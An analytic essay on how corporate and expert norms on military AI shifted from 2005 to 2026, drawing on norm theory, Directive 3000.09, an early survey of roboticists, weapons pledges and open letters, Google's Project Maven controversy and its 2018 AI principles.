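# How corporate and expert norms on military AI changed from 2005 to 2026, and how to measure the change

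## What a norm is and what can count as evidence that it changed

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use, whether to schedule repairs, read intercepted messages or pick out targets. The US military paid for much of the early research, but the most capable systems now come from commercial companies whose customers are mostly civilians. Each of those companies has had to decide what it will let armed forces do with its products, and their decisions have changed quickly. Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons. At the start of 2024, the leading American developers still restricted military use in their usage policies, the published rules on what customers may do with a company's models. By 2026, most of them had agreements to supply the US Department of Defense's classified networks for "any lawful use", meaning that the military may do whatever the law permits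 with a model, without further limits set by the company.

Those are changes in documents. It is harder to establish whether a norm changed with them, because a company's policy and its engineers' views can each change without the other.

### Belief, speech and conduct

A norm is a shared expectation within a group about what its members ought and ought not to do. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink 1998) similarly defines a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". The "ought" separates a norm from a habit. *Norms in Law and Economics*, a survey of how both fields use the word, classes regular behaviour that no attitude supports as mere convention rather than a norm. If a software company sold nothing to armies in 2010 only because no army had asked, it was not following a norm, and a later sale did not break one.

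A norm is a shared expectation, so it matters which group shares it. Academic AI researchers, Google's employees and the handful of companies that train the largest models are different groups, and an expectation that binds one may mean little to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* points out that social scientists have often blurred moral, social and legal norms. The distinction matters here because an engineer may refuse weapons work on grounds of conscience without expecting colleagues to do the same, and a personal conviction of that kind is not a norm. A survey that asks "would you work on this?" measures the engineer's own choice, while one that asks "should people in your field work on this?" comes closer to measuring the norm.

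Norms cannot be observed directly, though Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) note that interests and threats are no easier to observe. People who depart from a norm feel obliged to justify themselves, and researchers can study those justifications. The article's example is the American defence of land mines in South Korea. If the United States had not recognised an emerging norm against mines, it would have had no reason to justify keeping them. Finnemore and Sikkink also insist on measuring a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Otherwise the reasoning is circular: a company's sale to the army is taken as proof that the norm has gone, and the loss of the norm is then used to explain the sale.

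It therefore helps to distinguish what people believe, what they say in public and what they do, because the three often differ. Tallberg, Lundgren and colleagues (2018) measured how international organisations take up norms. They distinguished recognising a principle from adopting it in full, and found that some organisations never get past recognition, possibly because they recognise the principle only for show. A company may publish AI principles for the same reason. Conversely, an employee may object to a contract but keep quiet to protect their job.

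Silence is the hardest evidence to interpret, because people don't comment on a norm that everyone has absorbed. Finnemore and Sikkink noted that the journal they were writing in had published only one article on gender or women in fifty years. They suspected that a norm against such articles was so well absorbed that it never occurred to anyone to submit one. If an AI company has no published rule on weapons, its employees may take a prohibition for granted or may never have thought about the matter, and the missing rule doesn't show which.

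### How norms arise, and what makes one strong

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a life cycle with three stages. In *emergence*, people with strong convictions, called norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade others, usually through an organisation that gives them a platform. Their main example is Henry Dunant, the Swiss banker who helped to found the Red Cross after seeing the battle of Solferino. If the entrepreneurs win over enough important actors, the norm reaches a tipping point and a *cascade* follows, in which the remaining actors adopt the norm because they feel pressure to conform, want legitimacy and care about their self-esteem. For example, it took more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, for twenty countries to adopt women's suffrage, and some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. In the last stage, *internalisation*, people stop arguing about the norm because they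 take it for granted.

A norm may not complete the cycle, and many never reach the tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that tipping rarely happens before about a third of states have adopted the norm, and that it matters which states do. A state is "critical" if the norm's purpose fails without it. France and Britain counted as critical on land mines because they produced the mines.

The theory is about states and applies only partly to AI companies. Only a handful of firms are at the frontier, so a threshold of one third means about two companies, too few to call a cascade. The idea of a critical actor applies better, because a refusal to supply the military achieves little unless the firms whose models the Pentagon most wants join it. The life cycle mainly explains how norms rise, and other scholars have had to work out how they decay. Still, it suggests that if a norm against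 military AI never passed its tipping point, the norm failed to spread between 2018 and 2026 rather than collapsed.

How would one tell a strong norm from a weak one? Legro (1997), in *Which Norms Matter?*, proposed three signs:

- *Specificity* is how clearly the rule marks off what it forbids. "No weapons" is clearer than "no harmful uses", and both leave open whether software that helps to find a target counts.
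- *Durability* is how long the rule has stood and how it has come through challenges, including whether violators paid any price.
- *Concordance* is how widely the relevant actors affirm the rule in public, and whether they do so without reservations and special conditions.

A company rule scores poorly on durability, however firm its wording, if nobody has yet offered the company money to break it. Exception clauses, which let chosen customers (usually governments) depart from the published usage policy, count against concordance. Legro applied the scheme to three kinds of warfare that governments had tried to restrain before the Second World War: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and chemical weapons. The culture of the military organisations involved was a better explanation of who held back than the strength of the norm. He concluded that norms matter, though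 often less than their advocates suppose, which is a reason not to infer a company's conduct from how firmly its policy is worded.

### What "military AI" covers

Much confusion about who supports or opposes military AI arises because the term covers logistics and office work, intelligence and surveillance, advice to commanders, cyber operations, targeting, and weapons that attack on their own. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, sort these uses along two dimensions: whether the system plays a direct part in lethal force, and how much of the decision passes from people to the machine. A program that forecasts demand for spare parts is low on both. A program that proposes targets for an officer to approve plays a direct part in lethal force but formally leaves the decision with a person, though an officer with seconds to decide may approve whatever the program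 proposes. An autonomous weapon is high on both because, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action.

A person can consistently accept the spare-parts program and reject the autonomous weapon, because the objections to military AI apply to different uses. The argument that a machine should never make a life-and-death decision applies only to uses in which a machine makes that decision. The worry about errors applies to every use in which a mistake can kill, including intelligence summaries used to plan an air strike. Only an objection to helping armed forces at all, or to helping a particular government, also applies to payroll software. That last kind of objection can justify a blanket military ban, meaning a rule against all military use, but such a ban is much too broad if the objection is to machines deciding to kill.

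Public opinion follows these distinctions to some extent. In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six scenarios, which covered lethal and non-lethal uses at increasing levels of automation. Support was higher for non-lethal uses and fell as automation rose, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People who opposed lethal autonomy on principle were less willing to accept fully autonomous lethal force, but their opposition did not predict their views across all six uses well. The respondents were members of the public, so the results cannot stand in for the views of AI researchers. They do show how much answers depend on the use named in the question, and surveys about "military AI" and "killer robots" can find opposite majorities among the same people.

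### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

A company's red line (a use that it says it will not allow under any circumstances) often concerns autonomous weapons, so the American military's rule on them matters. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a version from 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon much as above, and includes weapons that an operator can override but that need no operator to choose a target. In a *semi-autonomous* weapon, an operator selects the targets or the specific group of targets, but the weapon may still find, track and rank candidates and time the shot.

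The central requirement of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase was already in the 2012 version, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the new version for keeping it without clearing up its ambiguity. The directive doesn't define "appropriate". *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers on Astral Codex Ten in early 2026, reports that the US government calls it a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a weapon. The post objects that the institution judging what is appropriate is the one that wants to use the weapon.

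The phrase does not require a person to approve each attack. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense and other reporters that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system. The directive instead requires most autonomous weapons to be approved by two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and to get another high-level approval before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks, provided that they target equipment.

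The directive does not cover large parts of military AI. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon, so it does not apply to a language model that summarises intelligence. It also binds only the Department of Defense. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* names the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, as one agency the directive does not bind.

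The directive is also policy, not statute, so the department can rewrite it. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the text and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later, the Arizona senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or weakened human judgment. A Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the "appropriate levels" phrase into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill's path through Congress was uncertain and the House version left more to the Pentagon. Even the Senate text does not define human judgment, as NOTUS's *The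 U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted. In late July, with the update still pending, Tan (2026) observed in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people routinely conflate the terms for different levels of autonomy. A company that ties its own limit to the directive therefore relies on a text that its customer, the Pentagon, can amend.

### What each kind of evidence captures

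Surveys, particularly anonymous ones, come closest to measuring what people believe. The wording of the questions can skew the results. A low response rate (the share of invited people who answer) can also skew them, because those who care most about an issue are often the most likely to reply.

Pledges and open letters are speech, and they record the positions people are willing to sign. Because signing is easy and nobody records who declined, a long list of names is weak evidence of how widely the position is held.

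Usage policies and published principles are also speech, but by a company rather than a person. They are very useful as evidence because anyone can date a change to the day and compare the wording before and after. They become more like conduct when a company enforces them.

Contracts are a form of conduct that can be costly, because a company that insists on a limit may lose the sale. Most contract text stays secret, however, so outsiders often depend on what the parties choose to release.

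Hiring shows what people do when a salary is at stake, but it is a proxy for norms. A move to a defence company may reflect a changed view of military work, or just a better offer. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) describes how researchers similarly use job data as a proxy for AI adoption, because surveys are slower and more expensive.

Staff protest is speech that puts the speaker at risk, up to dismissal or resignation. It shows how strongly some people feel but is weak evidence of how many agree with them.

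### Three readings and what each predicts

Three readings of the change lead to different expectations. On the *collapse reading*, a widely held norm against military AI work broke down. On the *narrowing reading*, the norm survived but shrank to a few uses, such as fully autonomous weapons. On the *thin-norm reading*, most of the field never held the norm, so company texts changed more than opinions did.

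| Evidence | Collapse | Narrowing | Thin norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Most experts oppose military work at first, and far fewer do later | Opposition to general military work falls, while opposition to autonomous weapons stays high | Most experts accept most military work throughout |
| Pledges | Broad early pledges draw wide support, then signers abandon them | Later pledges name fewer uses and still attract signers | The same small circle signs each time |
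| Policy texts | Companies delete bans and put nothing in their place | Companies swap general bans for a few named limits and keep those | Companies drop bans quickly, with little internal argument |
| Contracts | Companies that once refused accept any lawful use | Companies accept military work but hold out for a few limits, even at a cost | Companies sign once a large customer asks |
| Hiring | Reluctance to join defence employers fades | Reluctance persists for weapons work only | Defence work never put many candidates off |
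| Staff protest | Large protests die away | Protest continues, over a few named uses | A vocal minority protests and most staff stay out of it |

Policy texts and contracts are the best-documented evidence, but they are the least useful for telling whether a norm collapsed or was thin all along. Both readings predict that a company would delete its ban and sign contracts for any lawful use. They differ on what people believed before the deletion, and only surveys from that time can settle this, since nobody can now poll the engineers of 2017. Where early surveys are missing or badly worded, the question remains open.

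Narrowing is easier to test because, if a limit on autonomous weapons is an active norm, some company should at some point refuse a contract or accept a penalty to keep it. A limit that has survived only where no customer objected to it is weak evidence of narrowing.

Different readings can also be true of different groups. A norm might be weak among AI researchers at large but real inside one company whose founders cared about it, and what happened to it there would be little evidence of opinion elsewhere. A group's norm can also shift without anyone changing their mind. If the people who object to a Pentagon contract resign over it, the next staff survey will show less opposition, even if everyone who answers it thinks what they thought before.

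## The starting point, 2005 to 2012: military funding and the first survey of roboticists

The collapse and thin-norm readings differ on what experts believed before AI companies wrote any rules on military use. The earliest systematic evidence is a 2007 survey of roboticists. The military funded most robotics in the United States at the time, which affects how much the answers can prove.

### Who paid for American robotics

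In 2005 the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of American university science outside medicine, was spending less than $10 million a year on robotics. Japan's government expected to spend nearly $100 million that year, according to *U.S. Lags in Civilian Bots* (2005), a Military.com post about an international comparison of the field. The United States was falling behind Europe and Asia in every area except military and space robotics. Four years later, when 140 experts called for a national robotics plan, the Computing Research Association's *U.S. Lags Globally in Robotics Development* (2009) described American investment outside unmanned defence systems as "practically non-existent". Scientific American reported that the Pentagon planned to spend $4 billion on unmanned systems technology by 2010. The experts' plan led to a civilian programme, the National Robotics Initiative,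 but it started only in 2011, according to *A roadmap for US robotics* (2013). For most of these years, an American roboticist who didn't want Pentagon money had few other places to apply for funding.

Computer science more broadly had other funders, and its relations with the Pentagon were strained. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for the Pentagon's most speculative research, cut its support for university computing from $214 million in the 2001 fiscal year to $123 million in 2004, according to Computing Research Association figures. Computer scientists complained about the cut. IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Defense Dollars for Computer Science Plunge* reported that they also complained that the remaining money was going to near-term projects with a strictly military focus. In effect, they were asking for the older, more open-ended kind of military funding to come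 back.

### What "basic research" meant

Many academics distinguish basic research, which has no particular use in mind, from applied research, and feel able to take military money for the first. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) tested this distinction in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* by studying the Pentagon's solicitations, which are its agencies' public calls for research proposals. They started with 46,175 documents from the US government's grants website, kept the 9,292 from the Department of Defense, and then kept only the PDF files, which left 7,187 from late 2007 to late 2023. They built a searchable database, grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters to identify programmes that recur every year, and used a topic model, a statistical method that sorts passages by the words that tend to occur together. Then they chose documents to read closely.

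The method's main limit, which Widder and colleagues acknowledge, is that they offer indicative readings and did not set out to measure the whole collection. They therefore give no figure for the share of basic-research calls that mention weapons. Solicitations also record what the Pentagon hoped to buy, which may differ from what researchers delivered.

Within those limits, the examples show how officials attached military purposes to open scientific questions. The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, a yearly programme that the Pentagon classes as basic research, called in 2009 for machine vision that would copy the way primates look closely at the important points in a scene. Its 2011 call sought game theory that could model deception, because existing theory described "emotionless geniuses" rather than ordinary people. An Army call to historically Black colleges described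 research on laser sensing that could support field artillery targeting. DARPA was more direct in its Mind's Eye programme of 2010, which sought a "smart camera" for unmanned ground vehicles that would recognise actions, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, and send alerts by text message. Yet a civilian laboratory could have chosen to work on the same scientific problem, learning to recognise actions in video from a few labelled examples.

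Widder and colleagues conclude that the label "basic" shelters researchers from moral questions about their work. They openly criticise military funding, although Gururaja acknowledges that it pays for part of his own research. The same documents could also mean that officials added a military rationale to work they would have funded anyway. In The Village Voice's *Make Robots Not War* (2003), Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist then at the University of Texas at Austin, described how research with only a nominal military rationale can become military work. At the first renewal of a grant, he said, the programme officer asks only for a military example in the proposal. At the next, the laboratory has to work on some military applications, and after that the professor makes regular visits to commanders. After ten or twenty years, he said, the researcher has become "a different person" and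 thinks of their younger self as naive.

When one funder dominates a field, accepting its grants is weak evidence that a researcher approves of its aims. The physicist Peter Zimmerman opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile shield, but told the same newspaper that he had always advised friends to take the program's money and do some useful physics with it.

### The 2007 survey

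Lilia Moshkina and Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech ran an online survey about robots that can kill, with answers from roboticists, policymakers, people with military experience and the general public (*Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, 2007). In a conference paper on the roboticists alone, they wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the first formal survey of its kind. The US Army Research Office funded it under a project that also paid Arkin to design an "artificial conscience", software meant to keep an autonomous weapon within the laws of war, so both the funder and Arkin had an interest in whether people would accept such weapons.

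Respondents compared a human soldier, a robot that acts as an "extension" of the soldier controlling it, and an autonomous robot that makes its own decisions, including whether to use lethal force. They rated how acceptable each was, on a five-point scale, in six roles: crowd control, sentry duty, guarding prisoners, hostage rescue, reconnaissance and direct combat. They were told to assume that the autonomous robot would follow the same rules of engagement as a soldier. They also answered whether it was acceptable for each of the three to take human life, within the laws of war, in four situations: open warfare and covert operations, each at home and abroad. Half the questionnaires presented the cases in reverse order, which made no significant difference to the roboticists' answers.

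The table gives the percentage of roboticists who agreed or strongly agreed that each case was acceptable.

| | Human soldier | Robot as extension | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six roles | 86 | 74 | 53 |
| Reconnaissance | 92 | 94 | 88 |
| Crowd control | 79 | 57 | 31 |
| Taking human life, average of the four situations | 65 | 54 | 31 |

Whether a robot was autonomous made little difference to respondents' support for using it in reconnaissance, but a great deal of difference for crowd control. Moshkina and Arkin suggest that respondents were wary of robots in roles where they might use force on non-combatants. The 53% average therefore combines near-consensus in favour of autonomous robots for reconnaissance with a clear lack of support for them in crowd control. It does not show that half of roboticists accept autonomous weapons, since several of the roles need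 not involve killing anyone.

The question about taking human life is closer to the modern debate. Only 31% of roboticists accepted an autonomous robot in the situations it covered, but only 65% accepted a human soldier in them, so some of the resistance was to killing, or to covert operations, whoever does it. On a scale where 1 meant strong agreement and 3 was neutral, roboticists who grew up in the United States averaged 2.4 across all three cases, and those who grew up elsewhere averaged 3.3, which is slight disagreement. Many who accepted military robots must also have had misgivings about them, since 67% of the roboticists thought robots would make wars easier to start and 69% saw the risk to civilians as a significant concern.

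### Who answered and who gave up

Moshkina and Arkin recruited roboticists through a professional society's newsletter and magazine, handouts at three robotics events, newsgroups and their own web pages. They recruited members of the public through articles in *The Economist*, *Der Spiegel* and other outlets. People had to request a link to the survey, and 504 of the 618 who received one responded (82%). Because all 618 had already volunteered, this is not a response rate in the usual sense. The only group that Moshkina and Arkin contacted unprompted was 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, of whom 13 replied.

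Of the 517 people who responded, 430 gave answers complete enough to use, and 234 of those said they had experience of robotics research. Of these 234, 46% were between 21 and 30, so not all of them were senior scientists. In the same group, 27% also had military experience, and 45% had significant experience with military robots.

Moshkina and Arkin acknowledged that the sample had "coverage error", meaning that it left out people who had no internet access or never saw the announcements, and that respondents had selected themselves by interest. They thought the roboticists' data suffered least, since roboticists were all online and the announcements ran in the places they read. This reasonably addresses coverage but not self-selection, because a roboticist who disliked the subject could see the notice in the newsletter and ignore it.

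The 87 unusable questionnaires are consistent with this. About a quarter of these respondents stopped right after the consent form, and another 43% stopped when they reached the questions about which roles and situations were acceptable. Only one finished everything except the final section on personal details. Moshkina and Arkin inferred that most of these respondents quit because the material made them uncomfortable.

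Even in the extreme case where all 87 dropouts were roboticists who would have rejected every robot in every role, a majority would still accept the robot under a soldier's control, though acceptance would fall from 74% to about 54%. Acceptance of the autonomous robot would fall from 53% to about 39%. People who never asked for a link are the larger unknown, because no similar calculation is possible for them.

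Even a better sample would have left another gap, because Moshkina and Arkin asked about the *use* of robots in war but not whether roboticists ought to build them or take the Army's money. A norm about military work is an expectation about those choices.

### The refusers

Some researchers refused military funding. Steve Potter, a neuroscientist in Atlanta who built a robot controlled by living rat neurons, told The Village Voice that he had turned down money from Sandia National Laboratory and would not take any grant that turned out to come from DARPA. Illah Nourbakhsh, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, also avoided military funding, but said many more people in robotics took it. Others the newspaper asked struggled to think of anyone who refused. The physicist Steven Weinberg recalled that many scientists had refused during the Vietnam War, but knew of nobody who was doing so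 in 2003.

Refusing military funding could force a researcher to change fields. Kuipers said that he had to leave his work on cognitive maps for AI in medicine because the only agency interested in the maps wanted to build smart cruise missiles. As a Quaker he refused on religious grounds, and he described his stance to Trinity News as "a testimony", which has to be visible to be useful. He also granted that military agencies paid for some virtuous research. Arkin told the interviewer Ubois, at about the time of the survey, that Kuipers did not hold it against colleagues who took the money. Arkin said that he himself had received considerable Pentagon funding, like "any normal American professor in robotics". The two men respected each other's choices. If a norm against military work had been in force, Arkin would have had to justify himself, but he spoke of those who refused as colleagues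 with a different personal commitment.

Richard Vaughan, a roboticist in Canada, came closer to asserting a norm because he addressed other people's conduct. His web page *No Evil Robots* urged researchers to "just say no" to robot weapons and violent robot competitions. It argued that autonomous weapons would make killing easier by distancing the person responsible from the death. The page also linked to the Georgia Tech survey, so the people who chose to take the survey may have included committed opponents as well as enthusiasts.

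Organised opposition began in September 2009, when Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Rob Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield. ICRAC's archive of press coverage describes them as a physicist, a philosopher, a robotics expert and a bioethicist, so only one came from robotics. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) called on the international community to discuss an arms control regime for military robots. It proposed that the discussion include limits on the range and weapons of remotely controlled systems and a ban on armed autonomous ones, on the ground that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". The founders addressed governments and did not ask roboticists to turn down military grants.

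A year later ICRAC held a workshop in Berlin, where a majority of participants endorsed a longer statement. It allowed exceptions where automation in weapons had long been customary, or where it was needed to protect people from immediate threats. Twenty-one people signed it, including Lucy Suchman, who later co-wrote the study of Pentagon solicitations. Others disagreed about the ethics, the policy or the political strategy, and some could not endorse anything because of where they worked. Since experts concerned enough to attend could not agree, the wider profession probably had no settled view.

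### Did experts start out opposed?

People often describe the recent turn to military work as the breaking of a taboo. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) uses that word for technology companies, which until recently kept military projects quiet because they provoked bad reactions. It also traces steady Pentagon funding of AI research back to the 1960s. These claims are compatible only if the taboo applied to companies and their public, and not to academic AI research, which by 2005 had relied on defence grants for forty years.

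The evidence from 2005 to 2012 counts against a general norm of refusal in American robotics. Taking Pentagon money was ordinary, and those who declined it knew they were exceptions. In the 2007 survey, most of the roboticists who answered accepted robots in military roles when a soldier controlled them. The survey's flaws probably exaggerate that acceptance, but reversing the result would require a great many objectors among those who didn't answer. This fits the thin-norm reading better than the collapse reading.

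But fewer than a third of the roboticists accepted autonomous killing in 2007, well before any leading AI company had published a rule on it, and ICRAC's founders built their campaign around opposing it. Emily Hamner, a research assistant in Nourbakhsh's laboratory, had drawn a similar line in 2003, when she told The Village Voice that she would judge a military project on its specifics but would probably turn down a job training a shooting robot to recognise human targets. When companies later gave up broad bans but kept a limit on autonomous weapons, they arrived at roughly the position these roboticists already held. This makes it harder to prove that norms narrowed, because a narrow limit in 2026 need not be what remains of a wider one.

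The baseline also covers only one profession. Roboticists build machines that move about in the world, and the Pentagon was an obvious customer for many of them. The software engineers who later protested at Google had mostly joined a consumer internet company, and may well have had different expectations. Comparing the 2007 figures with those from the 2019 survey of machine learning researchers would not measure change, because the two surveys differed in both their questions and the profession they covered.

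## Pledges, protest and Google's weapons ban, 2013 to 2018

ICRAC's founders addressed governments in 2009 and asked nothing of engineers. Over the next nine years, opponents of autonomous weapons built an international campaign, collected thousands of researchers' signatures and drafted a pledge that bound its signers. In 2018 Google's employees also pushed their company out of a Pentagon contract. Some people took part in both movements, but the campaigners objected to weapons that choose their own targets, while the Google petitioners wanted their employer to build nothing for war.

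### From a treaty campaign to a personal pledge

Representatives of seven non-governmental organisations set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in New York in October 2012 and launched it in London on 23 April 2013. The campaign's *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) demanded a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, by treaty and through national laws. ICRAC and Human Rights Watch sat on the nine-member steering committee. Several of the organisations had helped to win the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, and one of the main spokespeople, Jody Williams, had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work on landmines. The campaigners were norm entrepreneurs in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, and they were reusing the method that had helped to win those treaties.

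Opponents of autonomous weapons gave four main reasons for a ban: machines lack the judgment that the laws of war require, nobody would clearly answer for a machine's mistakes, states would feel forced into an arms race, and leaders who risked fewer soldiers would go to war more readily. Landmine campaigners could point to people whom mines had maimed. Opponents of autonomous weapons had no such victims to point to, because armies had yet to deploy the weapons. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) expected this to keep limiting their case.

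On 28 July 2015, Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released an open letter at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Buenos Aires. The *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which many AI researchers signed, calls for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The ban would not cover cruise missiles or drones whose human operators choose every target. The signers expected AI to make battlefields safer in many ways, and they did not promise to turn down any work.

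The letter does contain something close to a norm, an expectation about how colleagues should behave. The signers wrote that most AI researchers have no interest in weapons work and "do not want others to tarnish their field" with it, though they cited no survey to support the word "most". They compared themselves to chemists and biologists, who had supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

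By January 2016, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed the call for a ban on autonomous weapons, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). The researchers included more than 14 current or past presidents of professional bodies, along with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and 21 of his staff. The total has since passed 34,000.

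In August 2017 Walsh helped organise a second letter, from founders of AI and robotics companies to the UN body discussing autonomous weapons. The press release, the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), said that 116 founders from 26 countries were urging the UN to ban the weapons. Fortune (2017) noticed that the letter itself was more cautious. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders ask governments to prevent an arms race and to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", but they do not use the word "ban". Most of the signers ran small firms. Hassabis signed, as did his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and Elon Musk, but nobody signed on behalf of Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook or Google as a whole. According to the organisers, only one company, Clearpath Robotics of Canada,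 had formally called for a ban before.

In 2018 researchers boycotted KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, over its new centre for defence AI. KAIST had opened the centre that February with the arms company Hanwha Systems, and the local press reported that it would join a global competition to develop autonomous arms. In the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), organised by Walsh, professors from 30 countries announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to its research until the president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reported the boycott on 4 April. By the next day the president had denied any intention of building such weapons, and on 9 April the 56 signers called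 the boycott off.

Legro treats penalties for violators as a sign of a durable norm, and the boycott briefly penalised KAIST. The boycott is the best evidence from these years that some researchers held a norm and would enforce it on others. The norm was narrow, though. The signers had not asked KAIST to close the centre or to part with Hanwha, and they lifted the boycott without either concession. They were also boycotting somebody else's employer. None of them worked in South Korea, and only four worked at American universities, where Pentagon grants would have made a similar boycott much more expensive.

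On 18 July 2018, at the IJCAI conference in Stockholm, the campaigners asked for a personal commitment. Signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* promise to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of autonomous weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute (2018), the initial signers included more than 160 organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries. Google DeepMind, University College London, Clearpath and the European Association for AI were among these organisations, but OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google as a whole were not.

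The pledge left signers free to do any other military work. One of the signing organisations is called Grupa Marcova Polska Defence.

### Project Maven

Google's employees were arguing about Project Maven, a Pentagon pilot programme that used machine learning to label people and objects in drone footage. Google was supplying some of the technology. Many employees learned of this only when word spread internally in late February 2018, and the press reported it soon afterwards. Global News quoted Google as saying that its technology was for "non-offensive uses only". A spokesperson said that the software flagged images for people to review and would save lives and spare people tedious work. Google also said that it supplied only open-source software, which the military could have used without its help. ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* replied that Google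 was supplying engineering help as well.

In April employees circulated a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, which opened with their belief that "Google should not be in the business of war". According to The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, more than 3,100 people had signed it. They wanted Google to leave Maven and to announce that it would never build "warfare technology". Depending on how one reads "warfare", this came close to demanding a blanket ban on military work.

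Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) reported that by mid-May nearly 4,000 employees had signed and about a dozen were resigning. The resignations show that these employees were willing to give up their jobs, but not that they shared a single norm. Some objected to AI in drone warfare, and some to any military work. Others complained that executives had become less open, or were unhappy that Google had sponsored a conservative political conference.

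The protest also spread beyond the company. The Tech Workers Coalition, a labour group, launched a petition calling on Google, IBM and Amazon to refuse Pentagon work. More than 90 academics signed a letter asking Google to end its part in Maven and to support a treaty against autonomous weapons, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. ICRAC founder Peter Asaro and Lucy Suchman, who had also signed the KAIST boycott, helped write the letter.

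At first the executives kept the contract. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended Maven at a staff meeting and then hosted debates with speakers on both sides. Google was also thought to be a leading contender for JEDI, a much larger Pentagon cloud computing contract. On 1 June the company announced it would not renew Maven. The contract would still run until it expired in 2019, according to Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military*, so the employees did not get the immediate cancellation they had asked for. According to Belfield, Google also dropped out of the bidding for JEDI in October.

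### What Google's principles excluded

The employees did not get a ban on military work either. In June 2018 Google published *AI at Google: our principles*, which set out seven objectives and then four kinds of application that the company would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injuring them
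- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- anything intended to breach human rights or generally recognised principles of international law

Immediately afterwards, Google said it would keep working with governments and the military "in many other areas", including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It also said it would look for more ways to help.

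Google qualified its exclusions. In the one on overall harm, it reserved the right to proceed where benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". The one on weapons depends on the words "principal purpose" and "directly". Maven's software sorted images for analysts, and its output could improve the targeting of drone strikes. A lawyer for Google could have argued that the software's principal purpose was to save analysts time, and a critic could have answered that finding a target directly facilitates an attack on it. It is therefore unclear whether the principles would have excluded the contract that prompted them. On Legro's test of specificity, they were clear about a missile's guidance system but vague about nearly everything leading up to its launch.

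Google also promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time", and in February 2025 it removed the weapons pledge. The pledge had limited weapons work but never banned military work in general. People who remember Google giving up military work in 2018 are thinking of the employees' demand, which the company never accepted. In Google's case, the narrowing reading therefore has to explain the loss of a weapons limit.

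### The argument for taking part

The best-known reply to the protesters, *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018), appeared in Nature within weeks. It was an opinion piece by someone who had led a study of AI and national security for the US intelligence agencies. The author argued that militaries would adopt AI as inevitably as they had adopted electricity, that the transition carried ethical and technical risks, and that the armed forces would need talented researchers to avoid crossing ethical lines. In the author's view, withdrawals such as Google's therefore created a "great moral hazard". The author added that the United States, Russia and China all expected AI to underlie military power, and that the United States was losing its monopoly on advantages such as stealth aircraft.

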